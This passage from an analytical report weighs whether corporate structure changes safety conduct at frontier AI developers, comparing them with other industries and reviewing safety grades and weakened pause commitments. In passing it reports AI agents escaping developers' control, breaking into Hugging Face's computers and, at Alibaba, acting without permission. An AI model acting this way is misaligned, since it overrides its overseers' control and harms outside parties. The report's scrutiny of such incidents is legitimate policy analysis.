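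Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware for breaching their duty to monitor safety, relying on *Marchand*, a case about contaminated ice cream. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main claim proceed. According to the allegations, which the court had to accept at that stage, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The case settled that November for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing.

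The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion and kept the plane out of service in the United States for 20 months. A well-informed owner who cared only about money would have fixed the sensor problem. The threat of losing revenue failed to protect passengers because the people making decisions either didn't know how large the risk was or didn't want to know. One case can't establish that a manufacturer with a different owner would have done better, but this one suggests that lawmakers shouldn't let AI developers' own staff certify their models without protecting those staff from managers. Caputo's proposals for safety teams were meant to provide that protection.

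### Companies owned by foundations

OpenAI's structure resembles one long used in Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, which makes the drug Ozempic. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns just over a quarter of Novo Nordisk's shares but has about three-quarters of the votes. The OpenAI Foundation likewise held about a quarter of OpenAI's shares at the restructuring and appoints all of the company's directors.

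Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and co-authors have found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than comparable companies. The lower borrowing is encouraging because debt seems to be bad for safety. After the buyouts that Cohn and colleagues studied, injuries fell less at companies that had borrowed more, and the decline in nursing homes was worst where debts and other liabilities were highest.

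Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann also found that Danish foundation-owned companies did better financially when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's board. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so OpenAI has chosen the arrangement that looks financially weaker in Denmark.

This research measures survival and profit, not whether foundation ownership prevents accidents. The case of Bosch gives reason to doubt that it does. A charitable foundation owns most of the German engineering company, though a separate trust holds nearly all the votes. In 2019 prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise staff who had supplied software that carmakers used to cheat on diesel emissions tests. The pollution harmed people who breathed the air, and an escaped AI agent may likewise harm people who have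 no dealings with its developer.

A foundation may also want its company to be more commercial. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly, the chair and six other directors stepped down over a dispute with the company's foundation, which wanted faster change. The foundation used its power over the board to improve the business, and the value of its own endowment depended on the result.

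### Why safety held up in some industries

Profit-seeking owners seem to have run nuclear plants at least as safely as the utilities did, whereas private equity made nursing homes more dangerous. Both industries had government rules and profit-seeking owners, but they differed in how closely the government inspected them, how easily outsiders could see harm, and whether owners lost money when something went wrong.

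| Industry | Inspection | Can outsiders see harm? | Does a failure cost the owner income? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Inspectors at every plant, with power to close it | Shutdowns and fires, yes; the risk of a meltdown, no | Yes, a closed plant earns nothing |
| Nursing homes | Periodic visits | Deaths, yes, but families can rarely tell whether poor care was the cause | Rarely, because government pays most of the bill and patients choose by distance |
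| Workplaces | Occasional visits | Mostly, through injury reports | Partly, through insurance premiums and lost contracts |
| Airlines | Continuing FAA oversight, partly delegated for aircraft design | Crashes, yes; poor maintenance, seldom | Yes, through lost passengers and grounded planes |
| Frontier AI | A few assessors, at companies that agree to have them | Only if the developer or a victim notices | Sometimes, if customers leave or the government blocks a model |

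Inspection of frontier AI developers is still more like inspection of nursing homes than of nuclear plants. METR's six assessors at Anthropic see a great deal, but they are there with the company's permission and can't stop a launch.

Almost everything else depends on seeing the harm. Inspectors can't close a plant, and customers can't leave a supplier, over a problem they don't know about. When someone dies in a nursing home, relatives usually can't tell whether more staff would have prevented the death, and Gupta and colleagues needed millions of records to find out. Someone harmed by an AI system may have the same difficulty. Hugging Face could see that agents had broken into its computers, but a company that loses its secrets to a more careful intruder might never learn which model was responsible, or that it had lost anything.

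The new owners of nuclear plants probably became careful because they lost income when a plant shut down. This incentive is much weaker for AI developers. A plant with a fault stops producing electricity, but a developer can usually go on selling its existing models while it deals with an accident in testing. OpenAI launched Astra within two months of disclosing the Hugging Face attack. A government can create the missing incentive by withdrawing models from sale, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026. If officials did this routinely after serious accidents and published their reasons, a developer's owners would have the same interest in avoiding accidents as a nuclear plant's owners have in avoiding shutdowns.

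It also matters who pays when the damage is larger than the lost income. The average American nursing home gets 75% of its revenue from the government, and Gupta and colleagues found that quality declined mostly in homes that relied more on Medicare. They suggest that homes would behave better if payments depended on how patients fared. In nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act requires plants to carry insurance for harm to people nearby. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the required amount at about $660 million at the time, and the Act limits what operators owe in a larger accident. AI developers have no equivalent insurance requirement.

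The economists who worked on incomplete contracts would expect most of this, since an owner's motives matter more when outsiders can't specify what they want or check that they got it. But financial pressure seems to matter at least as much as the type of owner. Airlines with low profits had more accidents, and companies that only just met their forecasts had more injuries. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and colleagues recount that managers under pressure to cut costs had removed a replacement pressure valve from the draft budget two years in a row.

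Frontier developers are unusually exposed to this kind of pressure. Anthropic has plenty of cash, but it owes hundreds of billions of dollars for computing whether or not its models sell, which is much like a large debt. A law that limited such commitments, or let developers postpone payments during a required safety test, would probably relieve the pressure more than changing who appoints the board.

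### Why rare catastrophes escape this kind of data

These studies could find an effect of ownership because workplace injuries and nursing home deaths are common. Researchers cannot compare frontier developers on catastrophes in the same way, and catastrophes may be the most important harm these developers could cause.

Suppose a careful type of owner has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careless type has a 2% chance. If three developers of each type operated for ten years, the careful group would have about a 74% chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the careless group about a 55% chance. The most likely result is that neither group has one, so the two look equally safe. A standard statistical test would need more than 2,000 developer-years of operation from each type to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and the technology would have changed completely long before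 then.

Researchers often use smaller failures as a proxy for the risk of a disaster. Hausman used fires and unplanned power changes, presuming that they rise and fall with that risk. The presumption is reasonable but not always true. An owner has stronger reasons to prevent small failures that interrupt production than to prevent a disaster whose damage would mostly fall on others. A profit-seeking owner could therefore reduce small failures while the risk of a disaster stayed the same or grew.

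Before the Texas City explosion, BP treated falling injury rates at its American refineries as a sign of safety. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker later concluded that these figures had hidden the risk. Injury rates mostly count slips, falls and strains, so they are a poor measure of the risk that a tower full of fuel will overflow.

The nearest thing to injury statistics for AI is the number of times a developer loses control of an agent. OpenAI told California about more than 80 such cases during testing. If a nonprofit's company reported 80 and an advertising company reported ten, the advertising company might be safer, or it might have run fewer tests, monitored its agents less closely or kept quiet about what it found. Rose saw the same problem in airlines' reports of minor incidents, since a careful airline may report more of them than a careless one.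 Crashes gave better data because airlines couldn't hide them. Outside assessors would have to count incidents in the same way at every AI developer before anyone could use the figures to compare owners.

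## Whether corporate form has changed what AI developers do

Outsiders can compare what AI developers promise, publish and give up for safety, though they can't yet compare how often developers lose control of an agent. If corporate form has changed behaviour, we would expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have made some sacrifices for safety that Google and Meta didn't, and to have stuck to them when rivals were close.

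### Different structures and the same need for money

Lévesque compared Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether their legal structures had affected their conduct, in a study that the AI Now Institute published on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic listed. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity, but Google has no special structure for it. OpenAI has changed form twice, most recently to a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its conduct can be compared with its own earlier conduct as well as with that of its rivals.

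Lévesque concludes that all three companies, despite their different structures, put profit ahead of mission whenever the two conflict. They do so because training and running models is so expensive that developers must keep raising capital. In 2024 OpenAI's loss was 134% of its revenue, and the company needed investors to cover it even though a nonprofit was in control.

The study makes a weaker claim and a stronger one. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which announces the study, states the weaker claim, that structure alone doesn't force AI companies to live up to their missions. A few clear cases of a mission-governed company choosing money over its mission are enough to support this. The stronger claim is that such companies choose money in every conflict between the two. A single exception would refute it, and Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on military use looks like one. A sceptic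 could reply that the refusal was good for Anthropic's reputation, but if every sacrifice counts as disguised self-interest, no conduct could show that a structure had worked.

Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the companies' missions further, but also to give outsiders new ways to enforce them, through shareholder activism and securities law. Securities law penalises listed companies for misleading investors. If a company told investors that it would test each model for as long as necessary and then cut the tests short, shareholders might sue over the false statement without having to show that directors had neglected the mission. Activists would find it harder to win votes at Anthropic and Meta, where founders control the result. These remedies would apply to Alphabet as well as Anthropic, so they resemble a uniform duty on listed companies more than a repair of the public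 benefit corporation form.

### Grades and legal form

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies. Seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to points, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area and then across areas. It also scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10.

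| Developer | Form in mid-2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Whistleblowing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | C+ | C+ (2.66) | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | C+ | C (2.28) | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a for-profit company | C | C (2.01) | 5.6 |
| Meta | For-profit company | D | D+ (1.32) | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | D | D− (0.88) | 0.0 |
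| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit company | D− | D− (0.87) | 0.5 |
| xAI | Part of a for-profit company | D | F (0.65) | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | D | F (0.47) | 0.0 |
| Mistral | For-profit company | Not graded | F (0.33) | 0.5 |

The two PBCs, Anthropic and OpenAI, came first and second. If every ranking of the nine companies were equally likely, a given pair would take the top two places one time in 36. But three of the other companies are Chinese and one is French, so they differ from Anthropic and OpenAI in much more than legal form. Among the five American-owned developers, the same result would happen by chance one time in ten.

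Corporate form also explains little of the variation in the grades. Google's grade is closer to OpenAI's than OpenAI's is to Anthropic's, and the grades of the ordinary companies range from 0.33 to 2.01.

The index is partly circular as evidence of whether corporate form matters, because one indicator in its governance area covers whether a company's legal structure includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic got a B in that area, OpenAI a C and Google a C−. Across the other five areas, Anthropic still leads, with letter grades averaging about 2.5, while OpenAI (about 2.1) and Google (about 2.0) are almost level.

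The grades also reward openness. The institute relies mainly on public documents and companies' answers to its survey, and it can't check most of what the companies say. Two indicators measure whether a company took part in the institute's own activities or similar campaigns, which a careful developer might decline to do. One is whether the company answered the survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

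Whistleblowing is a fairer comparison because the institute scored every policy against the same 29 criteria. Google's policy, which it described in its survey answers, scored between Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had worse records in practice than their policies suggested, and they were harshest on Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They did not make the same complaint about Anthropic.

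OpenAI's dealings with lawmakers look more like Google's than Anthropic's. The panel judged Anthropic's engagement with safety regulation generally positive and that of OpenAI and Google more hostile. It singled out OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53 and for changing its position on Illinois legislation within a month.

Companies of every corporate form shared some failings. None had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, on the flagship models the institute assessed. Almost none had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after the model was already in wide use inside the company.

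Some companies' grades also changed without a change in corporate form. Meta rose from D to D+ after publishing a fuller safety framework, and reviewers noticed a change in its attitude to risk after new leaders took over. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, although it had completed its conversion by the winter edition. If new managers can change a company's grade within months, its corporate form is at most one of several influences.

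### How promises to pause became weaker

Safety frameworks provide a better test, because they record what a company promised before the promise became hard to keep. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this version set out the protections each level of capability would need to keep risk acceptable, using a series of AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage that required the company to pause training if its models improved faster than its safety procedures.

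Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said the change kept what had worked and made its decisions more transparent and accountable. PC Gamer gave the reason more bluntly in its headline, calling a pause basically pointless when everybody else was blazing ahead. The policy (Anthropic, 2026) now includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which remained in the July version. According to the Future of Life Institute's panel, the company replaced a promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors do.

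The new policy is stronger in other ways. It adds regular risk reports, some of which go to external reviewers. The panel still rated Anthropic's framework the most detailed of the nine companies'. Anthropic stated in a later update that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It was always free to do so, and the old promise was useful because it limited that freedom. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models and now relies on arguments it finds reasonable. He still prefers that it break its commitments openly rather than silently.

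OpenAI had loosened its own framework ten months earlier, on 15 April 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlighted a clause that lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

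As part of that sharper focus, the company stopped tracking persuasion, saying that it did not meet its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced because the framework's first version had described a critical model as one that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief.

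*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review posted online soon after the revision, described the new structure as more sensible and praised the attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But the review said the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

Google DeepMind and Meta, which have ordinary corporate structures, also weakened their safety commitments. Google's April 2026 framework covers more dangers than before, including manipulation and models used internally, but a reviewer on the institute's panel judged that the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions. The panel said Meta had backslid too. According to one reviewer, all the developers allow themselves to apply their rules less strictly if competitors don't have similar ones.

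The condition has some justification. If a rival has already released a model that helps people write computer viruses, a developer prevents less harm by withholding a similar one and loses more customers. In the inequality for the $200 million test, E falls and C rises. The argument is much weaker for models that escape their developers' control, because a second escaped agent can do its own damage whatever the first one did. The condition also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone else.

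*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that all three of the top developers have "walked back or worked around" safety promises in the past two years, but it doesn't list the cases. If ARI means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the claim is right about promises to pause, and it could have included Meta. The frameworks haven't become weaker in every respect, though, since several now cover more risks and involve more outside review.

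These changes took place under very different structures. OpenAI added its competitor clause while a nonprofit controlled it and investors' profits were capped, six months before its conversion. Anthropic was a PBC with a trust when it dropped its promise, nine months before its listing. Neither structure prevented a change that two advertising companies also made, which suggests that competition had more influence than corporate form. A director who cared only about the mission might have voted for the same clauses if persuaded that a pause by one company would achieve nothing.

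Corporate form could matter more when a company's policy is to weigh the arguments, because a fixed rule leaves directors less to decide, while a weighing policy leaves the decision to whoever has power at the time. On paper, the companies differ in who can stop a release. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt one. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment, according to the panel, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a launch without its executives' agreement.

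New laws have affected companies of different forms in similar ways. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a legal compliance document separate from their older voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) says its older framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

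### xAI before and after its benefit status

xAI's change of form allows a comparison with the same founder on both sides. When it gave up benefit status in May 2024, it also escaped the annual reports on its public benefit that Nevada, where it was registered, requires. According to the Future of Life Institute, it last claimed the status in May 2025, in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The change became public that August.

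xAI's record since then has been poor. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, in a deal that valued it at about $250 billion. By that summer its grade had fallen from D to F, and it had failed to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. The panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It also cited reports that people had used xAI's Grok model to make sexual images of others, including children.

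Its August 2025 safety framework is better than most in that it sets numerical limits for some biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, while other developers mostly rely on descriptions. But the panel called the limits effectively non-binding because no procedure connects a breach to a decision about release.

The dates don't strongly support blaming all this on the loss of benefit status. xAI held the status for only 13 months, when it was new and had few products, so there is little earlier conduct to compare. Its grade also fell long after the change of form. Elon Musk ran the company throughout, and a founder who plans to take more risks might drop the status first, in which case the plan would explain both the change of form and the later conduct.

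The delay in discovering the change is more informative. For 15 months after xAI dropped its benefit status, hardly anyone outside the company seems to have noticed that its directors no longer had to consider the public. If that status had visibly restrained xAI, somebody would probably have asked why the restraint had ended.

### Costly choices at Anthropic and OpenAI

The best evidence that structure matters comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic lost the contract in February 2026 because it refused to lift its limits on military use, and OpenAI and Google reportedly sought to take its place. xAI had committed to deploying military AI "without ideological constraints", a phrase quoted by the Future of Life Institute.

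Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon became public in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause development. Its corporate structure was the same in both cases. It accepted a large loss to keep a limit on how customers use its models, but it would not promise to stop building better models while others continued. Perhaps it thought that giving in would do harm whatever its rivals did, and that pausing would do no good unless they paused too.

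The refusal sets Anthropic apart from OpenAI, though both have a mission and a body meant to protect it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that the details of their governance may explain the difference better than a clash of values. It points to a growing separation between OpenAI's commercial business and its foundation's philanthropy. Anthropic's trust makes no grants and exists mainly to choose directors. The explanation is plausible, but it isn't publicly known whether the trust had any part in the decision. Founders with the same beliefs might also have refused at an ordinary company they controlled.

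Anthropic's limits are also narrower than the dispute may suggest. Between 2024 and 2026 it reversed an earlier ban on military work, as did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The index's reviewers criticised the company over a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that its use had not crossed the company's red lines because a human made the final decision.

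Delayed releases are the other main evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working attacks for less than $50 a run. Anthropic had held the model back for months, and in June it released a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public.

OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2026. On the 7th, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that this conclusion and the attack on Hugging Face had made better monitoring and containment more urgent. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) called for a halt at the critical level. OpenAI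 paused some of its work, then launched Astra about a month after the first announcement.

The best-documented delays are at the two companies with unusual structures. But those companies also had some of the models most capable of attacking computers, so Google, Meta and xAI may not have faced the same decision. Anthropic's delay was also probably a smaller sacrifice than it looks, because its leaders felt they were ahead. In the race model, a company that is ahead can be more cautious than one that is behind, whatever its corporate form.

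The companies have taken similar positions on a longer pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down within days of each other, and that the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All three wanted rivals in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, and none offered to pause first. Amodei's later proposals are more specific, and Anthropic has since accepted a short delay on its own.

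Accidents in testing aren't confined to one corporate form either. OpenAI and Anthropic had incidents, and so did Alibaba Cloud, part of an ordinary company, where an agent acted without permission. The panel thought Alibaba had dealt with the problem properly. These are only the incidents that became public, so a company with no known incidents may have had some it didn't disclose.

### How little so few companies can show

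Unusual corporate structures are rare even among small AI companies. Idris's *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure* found them at only 4 of 96 American start-ups. Two frontier developers have them, and no two companies differ in form alone.

The biggest complication in isolating the effect of corporate form is that founders differ. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together and then gave trustees power over their board, so they were probably already more cautious than average. That caution could explain both the trust and the company's behaviour. Business models also differ, since Google and Meta can fund AI with advertising, while Anthropic and OpenAI have to sell it or raise money. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) therefore examined market strategy along with corporate structure when it compared the five American developers.

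Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems. OpenAI is the best candidate, but its conversion both removed the caps on profit and barred directors from considering shareholders' interests on safety. Removing the caps should make the company less careful, while the restriction on directors should make it more careful. If its conduct stayed the same, the changes might have had no effect, or they might have cancelled each other out.

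Current structures may also protect against the wrong people. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* asks whether AI companies have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening their shareholders. Shareholders have traditionally threatened a company's mission through lawsuits, activist campaigns and contested board elections, which structures like the public benefit corporation were designed to resist. At a private AI company, the bigger threat may come from others in the industry. Employees and a business partner helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023, though neither could outvote the nonprofit's board. If that is the main problem, a better design might still work, even though current structures have changed little.

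A structure might also matter only in a crisis. Anthropic's trust has existed for three years and OpenAI's restructuring agreement for one, a total of four years. If each company had a 10% chance of a decisive dispute each year, the chance of seeing none so far would be about two-thirds. Quiet years are therefore weak evidence either way about whether these safeguards work. The one open crisis on record is Altman's dismissal, and both companies have changed their rules since then.

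Anthropic may provide a better test of whether corporate form matters if a rival overtakes it. While Anthropic is near the front, its 14-day wait before using a new model for research does it relatively little harm. If it kept to the wait while losing customers, that would be harder to explain as good business, especially if Google or Meta had dropped a similar promise in the same position. Researchers would still have to find out who at Anthropic had insisted on waiting, because its seven founders could have done so even without a trust.
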